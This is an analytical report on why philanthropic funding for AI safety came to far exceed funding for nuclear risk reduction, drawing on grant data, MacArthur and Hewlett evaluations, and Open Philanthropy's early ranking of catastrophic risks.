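# Why AI Risk Now Attracts More Funding Than Nuclear Risk

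## The funding gap and the explanations offered for it

Nuclear war and advanced artificial intelligence could each kill a large part of humanity, and philanthropists fund work to study and reduce both dangers. Nuclear grants support research on arms control, unofficial talks between experts from rival states, advocacy, and the training of specialists. AI safety grants support technical research on keeping powerful AI under human control, policy work, and programmes that bring new people into the field. Foundations have funded nuclear work since the Cold War, while AI safety barely existed as a field before the mid-2010s.

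In 2017, nuclear work still received at least five times as much philanthropic money as AI safety. By 2025, AI safety received about twelve times as much as nuclear work, and the 2026 figure looks closer to forty times. The funding gap here means the ratio of annual AI safety grants to annual nuclear grants. Nobody keeps complete accounts for either field, so these ratios are rough.

### Counting the nuclear money

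Nuclear risk reduction funding means philanthropic grants intended to prevent or limit nuclear war, and excludes spending on the weapons themselves. Most published totals are based on one database, compiled from foundations' grant records by Candid, a data organisation, and the Peace and Security Funders Group, an association of foundations.

*The Changing Landscape of Nuclear Security Philanthropy* (Toma, 2022) used data from 2014 to 2020 to estimate philanthropic funding for the field at about $47 million a year. About $15 million of that came from the MacArthur Foundation, a large American foundation that had by then announced it would leave the field. Toma expected the annual total to settle near $42 million once MacArthur's last grants ran out. Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors and runs its own nuclear fund, puts the current figure at about $45 million worldwide in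 *Nuclear Weapons Policy*. It thinks less than half of that goes to the work most relevant to a catastrophe.

Yearly funding varied widely around these averages. Totals copied from the database into a question on the forecasting site Manifold, *What will be the level of philanthropic funding for nuclear issues*, rise from $45.9 million in 2016 to $83.7 million in 2018, then fall to $27.2 million in 2021. Totals for the same year can also differ between versions of the data. For 2017, Candid and the Peace and Security Funders Group (2019) counted 203 nuclear grants worth $48.1 million, while the later version that Manifold used gives $72.9 million, about 50% more.

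Part of the trouble is that foundations report their own grants and anonymous donors do not appear in the records at all, as ORS Impact's *Nuclear Challenges* (2020), an evaluation that MacArthur commissioned, points out. Classification is also a problem. At one time the largest entry under "nuclear issues" was a US government agency's payment for storing spent reactor fuel in Maryland, which few people would count as work to prevent nuclear war.

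The low totals for 2020 and 2021 therefore probably reflect late reporting as well as a real decline. They are close to the $30 million annual figure that circulated after MacArthur announced its departure. For a typical recent year, $45 million to $47 million is a better estimate, though the true number could be considerably higher or lower.

### Counting the AI money

AI safety funding means philanthropic grants intended to reduce severe harm from advanced AI. It excludes government institutes and what AI companies spend on their own safety teams. The dominant funder is Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025 and gets most of its money from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. According to Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security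 and fieldbuilding in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and was on track for more than $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million, equal to nearly eight years of nuclear philanthropy at the current rate.

The best count for AI safety as a whole is the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) from Manifund, which runs a platform for funding AI safety projects. The November bulletin lists thirteen funders, whose giving adds up to about $566 million for 2025 and an expected $1.85 billion for 2026. For comparison, Candid and the Peace and Security Funders Group found that 330 foundations gave $435 million in 2017 to peace and security work of every kind, from peacebuilding to cybersecurity.

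The bulletin's totals need some handling:

- **Scope.** Manifund has Coefficient Giving at $409 million for 2025, not $351 million, because it adds together two of the funder's public grant lists, one of which covers global catastrophic risks generally. With the lower number the 2025 total falls to about $508 million and the ratio to about 11.
- **Other causes.** The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn finances, counts for its full $35 million. An analysis on the Effective Altruism Forum, *SFF 2025 funding by cause area*, found that 86% went to AI, so the row is about $5 million too high.
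- **Omissions.** The Astralis Foundation has no entry for 2025, although it deployed more than $30 million in its first 18 months. The Future of Life Institute's $7 million in 2025 grants is also missing from the table.
- **Double counting.** Some money passes through two funders on its way to a project. The 2026 rows for Lightcone Commons and BlueDot Impact, plus Moskovitz's share of the Survival and Flourishing Fund round, come to about $85 million. Taking out all of it would lower the 2026 ratio from 41 to 39.

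The least certain of the large figures is the $250 million for the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI. Manifund estimated it from the foundation's statement in June that it was finalising more than $130 million in "AI resilience" grants, a programme that also covers biological threats and AI's effects on young people. The foundation had not published a list of those grants by November. Without the $250 million, the 2026 ratio is about 36.

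The forty-to-one ratio fairly describes what donors committed in 2026, but it would overstate the difference in what the two fields had to spend that year. When a funder is expanding fast with multi-year grants, it commits much more than its grantees actually spend in the same period. For example, two of the renewals that Coefficient Giving describes, for the research groups Redwood Research and Epoch AI, total about $138 million but run for two and three years, which is about $58 million a year.

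Better data on individual grants would help, and Manifund has started a public database called Trace. But according to the database's notes, Manifund relies on AI for most of the cause labels and guesses the totals for funders that don't publish them (Manifund, 2026).

In the table, the nuclear figures up to 2021 come from the Peace and Security data, and the later ones are rounded estimates from Toma and Longview. The AI figures before 2024 are rough reconstructions from grant lists and contemporary estimates. The 2024 AI figure adds the AI share of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's grants to Coefficient Giving's $168 million, and is probably a little low.

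| Year | Nuclear risk reduction ($ million) | AI safety ($ million) | Largest AI funder alone ($ million) | AI dollars per nuclear dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 45.9 | no good estimate | – | – |
| 2017 | 48.1 or 72.9 | about 9 | – | 0.1–0.2 |
| 2018 | 83.7 | no good estimate | – | – |
| 2019 | 49.8 | about 40 | – | 0.8 |
| 2020 | 33.5 | 10–50 | – | 0.3–1.5 |
| 2021 | 27.2 | over 30 | – | over 1.1 |
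| 2023 | about 47 | about 80 | about 46 | 1.7 |
| 2024 | about 45 | about 200 | 168 | 4.5 |
| 2025 | about 45 | 566 | 351 | 12.6 |
| 2026 (expected) | about 45 | 1,852 | over 1,000 | 41 |

### When AI overtook nuclear

Funding for AI risk overtook funding for nuclear risk between 2020 and 2023, most likely in 2021. The two were already close in 2019. For 2021, three AI commitments total $30.6 million, more than the $27.2 million recorded for the whole nuclear field: two cryptocurrency gifts of $15.6 million and $4 million to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an early AI safety organisation, and an $11 million grant over five years from Open Philanthropy to a research centre at Berkeley.

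That date depends on a nuclear figure that may be incomplete. If nuclear giving in 2021 was actually near its long-run average of $47 million, the crossover could have come a year or two later. It almost certainly came no later than 2023, when Open Philanthropy, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the smaller Long-Term Future Fund together gave AI safety about $80 million.

Counting one very large gift could make the switch look more sudden than it was. In 2021 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, received cryptocurrency worth $665 million. The table omits this gift because the institute did not grant the money to others that year, and its 2025 grants listed by Manifund were about one per cent of that sum.

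Funding for AI safety overtook funding for nuclear risk before the MacArthur Foundation had finished withdrawing from the nuclear field. The foundation's nuclear programme ended in 2024, according to its *Nuclear Challenges Capstone Evaluation and Learning Synthesis* (2024). AI safety's lead was small at first, and most of today's gap opened after 2023.

### Which side moved

The ratio of AI risk funding to nuclear risk funding has grown almost entirely because AI risk funding rose. With nuclear funding at $45 million, the 2026 ratio is about 41. If nuclear funding had stayed at the $47 million that Toma reported, the ratio would still be about 39.

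The same calculation works over a longer period. Between 2017 and 2026 AI safety funding grew by a factor of about 206, from $9 million to $1,852 million. If nuclear funding went from $47 million to $45 million, its decline multiplied the ratio by only 1.04. Together the two changes raised the ratio about 215-fold. Since the factors multiply, logarithms are the natural way to divide up the credit:

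log(change in ratio) = log(growth in AI money) + log(fall in nuclear money)

On that scale, growth in AI funding accounts for about 99% of the change. The 2017 AI figure is rough and covers a somewhat different set of spending from Manifund's, but even a twofold error would barely alter the result. If the nuclear baseline is the 2018 peak of $83.7 million, the choice least favourable to this result, AI growth still accounts for about 90%.

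MacArthur's exit greatly affected the organisations that depended on its grants, but it had much less effect on the ratio of AI safety funding to nuclear risk funding. If MacArthur had kept giving $15 million a year on top of today's $45 million, AI safety would still be getting about 31 times as much as nuclear risk.

AI safety funding cannot have come mainly from donors moving existing money out of nuclear work, because there was never enough nuclear money. This arithmetic does not show why nuclear philanthropy did not grow along with AI safety, as it could have. Something about the nuclear field may have kept new donors away, even though few dollars left it.

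### Government money

These totals cover only philanthropy, but governments also pay to reduce nuclear risk. Longview Philanthropy reports that the US federal budget for civilian nuclear risk reduction (arms control, safeguards on nuclear material, and programmes to secure or dismantle weapons) is about $2.3 billion a year, though it faces proposed cuts. That is about fifty times what philanthropists worldwide give to reduce nuclear risk. With this budget included, nuclear funding exceeds all the AI safety philanthropy expected in 2026.

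A complete comparison would also include public money for AI safety. The UK AI Security Institute, for example, leads a research fund of more than £27 million, to which companies and foundations also contribute. How donations should be split once all this money is counted is a separate and harder question.

Toma contrasts nuclear philanthropy with the $63.4 billion a year that the US government spends on nuclear forces. The comparison shows how small the philanthropic field is beside the forces it tries to restrain, but the figure does not measure how much anyone spends on preventing nuclear war.

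Philanthropic and government money also cannot simply replace each other. A government is unlikely to fund sustained criticism of its own nuclear policy, and it may be unable to talk to a rival when relations are bad. Longview Philanthropy cites the Pugwash Conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Iron Curtain met with philanthropic funding and helped shape the 1963 test ban. It also cites the Nunn-Lugar programme, under which the United States helped secure and dismantle Soviet weapons. Philanthropists supported the early work that turned a general worry about loose weapons into a concrete proposal, and Congress then paid for the programme. A small private grant can therefore sometimes direct much more public money, an effect that a comparison of totals does not show.

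### Six explanations

Many of the donors behind the AI figures have ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money and careers to wherever they do the most good by comparing causes explicitly. Its members usually compare problems on three measures. Scale is how much harm the problem could do. Tractability is how much of the problem an extra unit of money or work can be expected to remove. Neglectedness is how little money and work the problem already receives, which matters because early money usually achieves more than late money. A simple version combines them like this:

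value of an extra dollar = scale × tractability ÷ current spending

The division builds in diminishing returns, so that doubling a field's budget buys the same amount of progress whether the field starts with $10 million or $1 billion. Under this formula, if AI and nuclear war were equal in scale and tractability, a dollar given to nuclear work in 2026 would do about forty times as much good as a dollar given to AI safety. Donors who choose AI anyway must think that AI's scale and tractability make up the difference, count government spending in the formula's last term, or decide on some other basis.

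Several of the following explanations for the gap could be true at once, so it helps to know what evidence would count against each.

Donors may give more to AI risk because they are following published estimates of its scale. Some researchers think AI is much more likely than nuclear war to cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. If donors are following these estimates, we should expect forecasters to rate AI as clearly more likely to cause such a catastrophe, and the explanation would be doubtful if careful forecasters rated the two about equally.

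Another possible explanation is that the danger from AI may have grown. Coefficient Giving cites this as a main reason for its expansion. Its staff now think AI capable of transforming society may arrive within a few years, sooner than they used to expect. But nuclear dangers have grown too. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals, expired in February 2026 with no successor under negotiation, and China is building roughly 100 warheads a year. If donors respond to rising danger, nuclear giving should have risen as well.

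Stalled arms control may explain the gap if foundations that saw treaties collapsing concluded that their grants could no longer achieve much. In that case, foundations should have cut back after negotiations soured, not while talks were going well. Poor prospects must also have kept new donors out, because so little of the gap comes from lost nuclear money.

One possible explanation is perceived novelty, which is unrelated to the merits of either cause. People have lived with nuclear weapons for eighty years and may have stopped noticing them, while AI is new and constantly in the news. But if novelty were the only cause, giving should jump when the danger first gets wide attention and then level off as people get used to it. A decade of accelerating growth would be hard to explain that way.

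Another possible explanation for the gap is who the donors are. Todd (2025), in *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities in AI safety*, estimated that more than half of philanthropic AI safety money came from Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Tuna, by way of Open Philanthropy. With giving this concentrated, the views of a few people who share advisers and ways of comparing causes could produce most of the gap. This explanation would be wrong if funders with no connection to effective altruism favoured AI over nuclear work just as heavily.

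The technology-wealth explanation is that AI safety has more money because the people who worry about AI became very rich, some of them from AI itself. It overlaps with the donor-network explanation, since Moskovitz and Tallinn both made their money in technology, but the two are distinct. Coefficient Giving is already preparing its grantees for a possible wave of new donations, though it does not know how much will arrive or when. If wealth is the cause, AI giving should speed up after these donors' fortunes grow, so an earlier surge would need another explanation.

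## MacArthur's exit from nuclear grantmaking and the stall in arms control

The MacArthur Foundation and the Carnegie Corporation of New York were the two largest funders of nuclear work. According to MacArthur's *A Year of Critical Work and Tough Calls*, the foundation decided at the end of 2020 to end its nuclear grants, a few months after outside evaluators found that it was not on course to reach its goals. Its departure barely changed the ratio of AI to nuclear funding, but its reasons might also explain why other donors stayed away. If they doubt that nuclear work achieves much, the best evidence should come from a funder like MacArthur that measured its results before leaving.

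### The 2015 Big Bet

MacArthur gave $460 million to nuclear security over three decades, according to its overview of the programme, before it turned this work into a "Big Bet" in 2015. Big Bets were time-limited programmes meant to bring about transformative change. This one aimed to end production of highly enriched uranium and plutonium, the materials states need to build nuclear weapons, and to eliminate existing stocks. States had cut their warheads from about 70,000 at the height of the Cold War to nearly 16,000, but had not cut their stocks of these materials to match.

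The goal looked ambitious but plausible at the time. Governments held a series of Nuclear Security Summits between 2010 and 2016, which led many countries to reduce or give up their weapons-usable material.

MacArthur's plan, or "theory of change", had four steps:

1. Grantees develop policy proposals, arrange unofficial talks between rival countries and train specialists.
2. Officials learn about the proposals, and the talks keep communication open.
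3. By 2025, the "nuclear regime" (the treaties, agreements and habits of restraint that govern nuclear weapons and materials) becomes stable.
4. By 2030, governments negotiate an agreement to end production and eliminate stocks worldwide.

At the same time, grantees would work on nuclear material country by country, since success in some places might make a global agreement easier. They could carry out the first step themselves and had some influence over the second, but the last two were up to governments.

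Between October 2014 and June 2020, MacArthur made 228 grants to 88 organisations, worth $100.8 million in total, or about $440,000 per grant. After Donald Trump's election in 2016, it put more money into protecting existing agreements. But it kept the same approaches and goals, even though grantees now had more chances to slow a decline than to make improvements. The 2025 date also rested on the assumption that American voters would elect a president in 2020 who supported the regime, and that progress would then take that president's whole term.

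### What the evaluators found

MacArthur hired the consultancy ORS Impact to assess the programme. The *2020 Evaluation & Learning Synthesis* (Gienapp, Chew and colleagues, 2020) covers what the consultancy's team learned between May 2019 and June 2020. The team interviewed grantees, government officials and other experts, and surveyed grantees and nuclear funders. It also analysed what members of Congress said and did on nuclear issues, and tracked countries' stocks of nuclear material.

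This method can show whether grantees reached officials and whether officials found the work useful, but it is much weaker at showing what would have happened without the grants. The evaluators acknowledged that it was hard to isolate MacArthur's contribution, and looked for patterns supported by several kinds of evidence.

Gienapp and colleagues classed gains as "palliative" if they slowed a decline, "stabilising" if they stopped it, and "transformative" if they improved the situation. On treaties and diplomacy, the gains were mostly palliative. Grantees helped maintain communication between countries while the United States withdrew from the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, the Open Skies Treaty and the Iran nuclear deal. They reached only a small number of members of Congress and had trouble influencing top officials in the Trump administration. Gienapp and colleagues partly attributed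 this to the limited role of civil society, which can offer advice and host discussions but cannot make the decisions.

The country-level work produced more concrete results. Grantees contributed to the closure of a plutonium facility in South Carolina and to a decision to fund research on running American submarines on low-enriched uranium. They also helped develop options for Japan's excess plutonium and for long-term storage in Finland. But a proposed global treaty to ban production of weapons material had not reached formal negotiations, and the evaluators doubted that grantees could unblock it.

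The evaluators concluded overall that MacArthur had no clear "line of sight" to a stable regime by 2025 unless both the political landscape and the strategy changed. They found no line of sight to the 2030 agreement either. They gave several possible reasons for the limited progress, including the difficult political environment, insufficient data and gaps in MacArthur's plan. These reasons have different implications for the tractability explanation, because hostile politics would affect any funder of nuclear work, while gaps in the plan would affect only MacArthur.

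In its summary of the evaluation, the MacArthur Foundation calls any broader application of the findings "a misuse of this report", because ORS Impact judged only one strategy against that strategy's own goals and deadlines. It did not assess the whole nuclear field, or even the grantees' work in general. For instance, a group working to prevent accidental launches could be doing very well while talks on weapons material made no progress.

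### Why MacArthur left

MacArthur announced in February 2021 that it would wind down its nuclear programme. In the foundation's own explanation, Chang, Kalionzes and Schlater, who ran the programme, said they did not see a way to reach the strategy's ambitious goals within its timeframe. The staff and board considered the evaluation along with several other factors.

This is a good reason to abandon the strategy, but it does not explain why MacArthur left the field altogether. The Arms Control Association's *'A Blow' to Efforts to Reduce Nuclear Risks* calls it "puzzling" that the board did not adjust its goals and move the money to nuclear work with better prospects. The association had a financial interest in the decision, since MacArthur supplied $400,000 of its $1.6 million annual budget. Still, the evaluators had listed several openings for further work, including the review conferences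 of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, where civil society groups have an established role, and safety and security rules for new types of reactor.

Some people close to the programme think the real causes were internal. Krepon, a long-time grantee at the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, argues in *Time for a Big Philanthropic Bet* that "fashions change in grant making" and that MacArthur's new leadership had grown tired of the subject. He points out that MacArthur's assets had grown with the stock market, so it had no financial need to choose between nuclear arms control and other causes. Others in the field noted that a new president was reviewing MacArthur's priorities and that the head of its nuclear programme had left for another foundation. On this account, nobody senior remained by mid-2020 to argue for the nuclear grants.

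These critics depended on MacArthur's money and did not attend its board meetings, so their account warrants some caution. But the timing gives them some support, because the end of 2020 was an odd moment to give up if MacArthur was responding only to political prospects. Voters had just replaced Trump with Joe Biden, who was much closer to the kind of president the 2025 goal had assumed. New START, whose renewal the evaluators had considered uncertain, stayed in force until February 2026.

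Another explanation is that MacArthur never meant the programme to last. Inside Philanthropy's *How MacArthur Is Winding Down 40 Years of Nuclear Security Funding* reports Chang as saying that each Big Bet would end, on varying timetables. The three besides nuclear security covered climate change, criminal justice and Nigeria. According to Inside Philanthropy's *MacArthur’s Big Bets Are Winding Down*, the Big Bets gave a total of $1.05 billion to 483 nonprofits.

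The time limit cannot fully explain the exit, because the MacArthur Foundation's final evaluation states that the nuclear programme ended earlier than planned, following the review in late 2020. The limit probably made some kind of exit likely, and the poor evaluation probably brought it forward. The internal changes may explain why MacArthur did not start a new nuclear programme to replace the old one. Doubts about tractability did influence MacArthur, but they concerned whether one plan would meet its deadlines, and they came when the foundation was already open to leaving.

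### The closing programme

MacArthur ended its nuclear grantmaking gradually, spending about $30 million on a "capstone" programme from 2021. Chang and colleagues describe the programme as focusing less on specific policy outcomes and more on strengthening the field. The evaluation team interviewed 68 people between December 2022 and July 2024 and rated progress on four goals, using a scale on which "some progress" was lower than "mixed progress".

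| Goal | Grants ($ million) | Grantees | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support the field's main organisations | 12.8 | 10 | Good progress |
| Bring in new people and organisations | 5.5 | 13 | Mixed progress |
| Challenge the theory of nuclear deterrence | 4.3 | 5 | Some progress |
| Reduce security risks as nuclear power expands | 3.1 | 5 | Some progress |

The best-rated part of the programme mostly helped organisations cope with MacArthur's departure. Nearly half of those grantees found some replacement money, but most worried about whether they could keep working as before. A few grantees in the second group reported that women and people of colour who had recently joined the field were the first to leave, because of limited funding and poor working conditions. The research on deterrence, the idea that the threat of retaliation prevents attack, had brought new scholars together but had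 not fundamentally changed the theory, which was a lot to expect in two years.

The evaluators credited the nuclear field as a whole with a vast knowledge base. But they also found that the same people had led it for decades, newcomers struggled to establish themselves, and the field had not built public political power behind its goals. These weaknesses could put off donors regardless of relations between Washington and Moscow. They are also partly a result of low funding, so they do not show that more money would be wasted. The evaluators thought MacArthur had left at "a sensitive moment", with global risks rising.

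### Hewlett and the earlier departures

ORS Impact also evaluated the Hewlett Foundation's nuclear grantmaking, which allows a useful comparison. *The William and Flora Hewlett Foundation's Nuclear Security Initiative* (2015) covers 128 grants worth $24.7 million, made between 2008 and 2014. Hewlett entered the field because prospects looked unusually good. In 2007, four senior American statesmen, including Henry Kissinger, had called for a world without nuclear weapons, and Barack Obama, who had a strong interest in the subject, then won the presidency.

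The evaluators interviewed 35 people and analysed 720 reports from grantees and Hewlett's staff. They concluded that Hewlett deserved part of the credit for New START, which the United States adopted in 2010. Before Hewlett arrived, nuclear groups often published research separately, whether or not policymakers were considering the issue. Hewlett also paid for advocacy and communications, and its grants allowed the Ploughshares Fund, another nuclear funder, to coordinate a joint campaign for the treaty. Hewlett backed a code of conduct for companies that export nuclear reactors, too.

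ORS Impact criticised how Hewlett measured success. The foundation had set more than 100 policy targets for a programme that spent a few million dollars a year. It kept one of them, the adoption of the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, after some interviewees thought the political opportunity had passed. Talks with China and within NATO seemed to have failed when grantees judged them against the targets. When the evaluators asked further questions, grantees described real progress, such as more of a common language between American and Chinese experts. A programme can therefore look intractable partly because its funder set targets that didn't suit its budget or timetable. MacArthur's 2030 goal may have had the same problem on a larger scale.

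Hewlett always planned to leave nuclear grantmaking eventually but set no date at the outset, and other funders found its exit abrupt. When it made its last grants in 2014, relations with Russia were poor, but its grantees were supporting negotiations with Iran that produced a deal the following year. Hewlett left a few years after a major success and while the Iran talks were promising, which does not fit the idea that foundations leave when diplomacy stalls.

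The stall in arms control explains earlier funders' exits even less well than it explains MacArthur's. *Reclaiming Relevance* (Persbo and Seyle, 2025) quotes figures from a former MacArthur vice president showing that 75 foundations were making grants in international security in 1984, 55 in 1988 and 25 in 1994. The number fell by two-thirds during the decade in which Washington and Moscow agreed to the deepest nuclear cuts in history. However, the figures cover international security in general, and some funders at the time did think that arms control had stalled. Others were turning to terrorism and civil wars as the Cold War ended. The Ford Foundation and the W. Alton Jones Foundation left in the 2000s.

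Few new donors replaced those that left, and this matters more for the funding gap than any single exit. According to Inside Philanthropy, peace-related grants make up less than 1% of foundation giving, and fewer than 20% of funders surveyed consider the subject very important to their work. Persbo and Seyle suggest that funders weighed the immediate need and the likely effect of their grants, and perhaps gave too little weight to the size of the risk. This account includes both doubts about tractability and a lack of interest.

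### Where the money went

Krepon wrote that MacArthur had moved on to a big bet on ending homelessness. It is hard to establish whether money from its nuclear programme paid for that, because a foundation's general budget supports all of its programmes, but it is possible to check whether MacArthur moved into AI safety.

MacArthur later became a significant AI funder. In October 2025 it joined Humanity AI, a coalition of ten foundations that also includes Ford, Mellon and the Omidyar Network. The MacArthur Foundation's *Humanity AI Commits $500 Million to Build a People-Centered Future for AI* describes a five-year commitment covering democracy, education, culture, work and security. That is about $100 million a year, more than twice what philanthropists give to nuclear risk reduction. MacArthur also started a Big Bet, AI Opportunity, focused on the economy and the workforce.

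Very little of this counts as AI safety funding. Even under "security", the examples that the coalition gives are driverless cars and automated decisions about credit. The grants themselves show the same pattern:

- **MacArthur's own grants.** The MacArthur Foundation's *$10 Million to Advance AI By and For People* lists eight grants. They include $2 million for a forum on AI and social science at the London School of Economics, $1 million for journalism about AI and $1 million for research on jobs. The nearest to AI safety are $2 million to the AI Now Institute for work on national security, $2 million to the Brookings Institution for policy work and $1 million to New America for work that includes geopolitics.
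- **The shared fund.** The first round, in the Mellon Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* (2026), provided $8 million. Most of the named organisations received $500,000 each for work on subjects such as labour, civil liberties and higher education. Another $3 million went to a project that will bring communities together in libraries to discuss AI.
- **The open call.** Humanity AI (2026) invited applications for a further $10 million in September, but only for projects on education, work and culture.

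Those three MacArthur grants and the shared fund's grants to the AI Now Institute, the Council on Foreign Relations and the Partnership on AI total $6.5 million, or about 1% of what donors gave to AI safety in 2025. This is a generous count, and a strict one might include none of these grants.

MacArthur joined Humanity AI almost five years after deciding to leave nuclear work, and it chose to focus on AI's effects on society rather than the catastrophic risks that concern AI safety donors. It therefore did not leave nuclear work for AI safety. Its record does suggest that large foundations outside effective altruism can find considerable money for AI while not funding nuclear work.

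### The case that nuclear work is tractable

MacArthur's evaluators asked whether a strategy would reach a goal by a certain date. This does not measure tractability, because a programme can miss its goal completely and still reduce risk enough to be worth funding.

Bunn (2026), in *Reducing the Risk of Nuclear War*, describes a path from peace to crisis, then to conflict, then to nuclear use, and argues for reducing the risk at every step. The yearly chance of nuclear war along this path is a product:

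chance of nuclear use = chance of a crisis × chance that the crisis becomes a conflict × chance that the conflict turns nuclear

Halving any one of these halves the total, and none of them requires a treaty on plutonium. Bunn also notes that even a one-in-a-thousand yearly chance comes to almost one in ten over a century.

If a war with that yearly chance would kill 100 million people, a $15 million programme that lowered the chance by 1% of its value for one year would save 1,000 lives on average, at $15,000 each. The 1% is invented for illustration and is not an estimate of what MacArthur's grants achieved. But evaluators would probably call such a programme palliative, and it would offer no clear path to a world without weapons material. Nobody could detect a change that small, so donors have to judge the programme by the quality of its work and by past cases.

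The Nunn-Lugar programme for dismantling Soviet weapons is the best past case of philanthropists paying for expertise and relationships before anyone knew exactly when Congress would need them. Senator Sam Nunn's first attempt met resistance, partly because some colleagues felt they could not defend it in a one-minute sound bite. He then worked with Richard Lugar, a Republican. Both were already taking part in a Carnegie Corporation group on weapons proliferation, and several of the group's members contributed to a study of where the Soviet weapons and materials were.

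Kennette Benedict, who directed MacArthur's peace and security programme, goes further in the MacArthur Foundation's *Four Decades in Pursuit of a More Peaceful World*, linking the people who worked out how to make reductions possible to the fall from 68,000 warheads to about 12,700. Ploughshares' *Forty-five years of building a safer world* (2026), a fundraising page, describes a similar fall alongside its own history. Both funders are describing their own work, and most of the reductions followed from decisions in Washington and Moscow as the Cold War ended. The former MacArthur vice president whom Persbo and Seyle quote was more sceptical, saying that many analysts seemed to think private support "probably did not have a major impact" on the end of the Cold War.

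Krepon's stronger argument for the donors is his list of specific ideas that outside experts developed before governments adopted them, including the theory of arms control. He also argues that every year without nuclear war is a success for the donors, but that test is too easy, since the world also avoided nuclear war in the years before MacArthur made any nuclear grants.

Toma credits nuclear experts outside government with contributing to three more recent successes: the Nuclear Security Summits, the Iran deal and New START. The summits ended in 2016, the Iran deal collapsed after the United States withdrew, and New START has expired. This is a fair point against nuclear philanthropy, because a donor cannot assume that a gain will last, but the gains still had value. New START limited the two largest arsenals for about fifteen years, and uranium that a country gave up in 2012 is still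 gone.

### Limiting a nuclear war once it has begun

Part of the problem could be that donors have been funding the wrong kind of nuclear work. *Global Catastrophic Nuclear Risk*, a guide from Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on giving, argues for work "to the right of boom", meaning efforts to stop escalation, limit the war and end it after the first weapon explodes. One example is communication links that still function during a war.

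The argument starts from the claim that damage grows faster than the size of the war. Suppose nine nuclear wars in ten stay limited and kill a million people, while the tenth escalates and kills a billion. The average toll is then about 101 million, and the escalated war accounts for more than 99% of it. Halving the chance of escalation would lower the average to about 51 million, which reduces expected deaths almost as much as halving the chance of any nuclear war.

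Most nuclear funders try to prevent the first use of a weapon, and Founders Pledge thinks they may avoid work on what happens after that for ideological reasons. Since nobody knows which interventions work best, Founders Pledge advises donors to favour neglected approaches.

This is a reasonable way to choose between uncertain options, but it doesn't show that limiting a nuclear war is tractable. Founders Pledge says the tractability of escalation control is unknown. The work could also backfire. Bunn points out that leaders might choose to use a few nuclear weapons because they believe the war would stay limited. Better tools for limiting a war could make that belief more common, and so make a nuclear war more likely to start even as they make it less likely to escalate. Donors would need to know which effect is larger, and they can't because the field is untested. Still, the argument for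 this work undermines the claim that donors have already tried everything in nuclear work and found that it fails.

### Whether AI governance is more tractable

Tractability can explain the funding gap only if AI work looks more tractable than nuclear work. Poor prospects for arms control don't explain the gap by themselves, because AI governance (the laws, agreements and company rules for building and using AI) could have poor prospects too.

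The need for cooperation between the United States and China is a major obstacle to both nuclear arms control and a global limit on dangerous AI. Kroenig and Marine (2026) argue in *Washington should pursue trilateral arms control* that agreements between two powers no longer suit a world in which China is becoming a third nuclear superpower. Diaz-Maurin and Mecklin (2026) report in *AI for peace* on a meeting near the Vatican where Nobel laureates, scientists and religious leaders urged governments to halt both arms races together. Campaigners are still asking for an enforceable global limit on AI, as they are for one on weapons material.

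In some ways nuclear weapons are easier to govern than AI. Only nine states have them, inspectors can count missiles and measure uranium, and governments have decades of experience with treaties. AI software is easy to copy and hard to count, and many companies have a commercial reason to keep improving it.

AI also has some advantages. The field is younger and its rules are still taking shape, so early work may have more influence. A company can change how it tests or releases a model without waiting for a treaty. Most importantly, much AI safety funding pays for technical research, and researchers can make progress on controlling AI systems without government permission. Nuclear funders have few equivalent options because governments own the weapons. However, technical results reduce the danger only if AI developers use them, including when a competitor is moving faster.

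A fair test would hold AI funders to MacArthur's standard. Published research, trained specialists and better-informed officials would count as short-term outcomes, which MacArthur's grantees also achieved. The evaluators complained that they could not connect such outcomes to a safer world by a given date. An AI funder with a ten-year goal of binding international limits would probably find it just as hard to show that connection.

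Preferring AI to nuclear risk also now requires a larger difference in tractability. When MacArthur announced its exit in 2021, the two fields received similar amounts, so a donor who thought the risks equally large had to believe only that AI was slightly more tractable. By 2026, leaving government money aside, the same donor would have to believe AI was about forty times more tractable. A donor who thought the risk from AI was ten times larger would need only a fourfold difference. MacArthur's evaluators never estimated how much risk each dollar removed, so the comparison lacks even a nuclear estimate.

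## How Open Philanthropy and the Future Fund treated nuclear risk

MacArthur's record shows why a funder might leave nuclear work, but MacArthur never became a major AI safety funder. Open Philanthropy did, after looking at both risks in 2014 and 2015 and publishing much of its reasoning. Its decision is therefore a good test of the donor-network explanation. If friends and advisers in effective altruism drove the choice, Open Philanthropy should have passed over nuclear work for causes the movement already favoured. Staff applying general criteria would instead have passed over it for reasons that also counted against other causes.

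### Ranking the risks

Open Philanthropy grew out of a partnership between Good Ventures and GiveWell, a charity evaluator. In 2014 its staff wanted to pick a few global catastrophic risks to work on for several years, and were ready to commit $5 million to $30 million a year to each. They judged causes on importance, tractability and "crowdedness", the opposite of neglectedness.

That June, Berger's *Potential Global Catastrophic Risk Focus Areas* ranked biosecurity first, geoengineering (cooling the planet artificially) second and AI third. Nuclear weapons did well on importance, because Berger thought they were the only other risk the staff had examined that could match these three for extreme harm. But they did badly on crowdedness, because foundations already gave tens of millions of dollars a year to reduce nuclear risk. Apart from climate change, Berger knew of no other global catastrophic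 risk that attracted more than single-digit millions.

AI's place on the list was uncertain. Berger reported that the staff disagreed about it, noted that most AI researchers seemed unworried, and guessed that AI would receive less money than the other two. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded GiveWell and helped lead the project, added a note saying he found AI considerably more promising than Berger did.

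### The nuclear investigation

Open Philanthropy's *Nuclear Weapons Policy* (2015) describes a "shallow investigation", a brief look that helps staff decide what to study further. It asks which nuclear dangers matter most, what a philanthropist could pay for, who is already funding work, and what is missing. Open Philanthropy spoke to 12 people, including the heads of the Ploughshares Fund and programme officers at the Carnegie Corporation and Hewlett.

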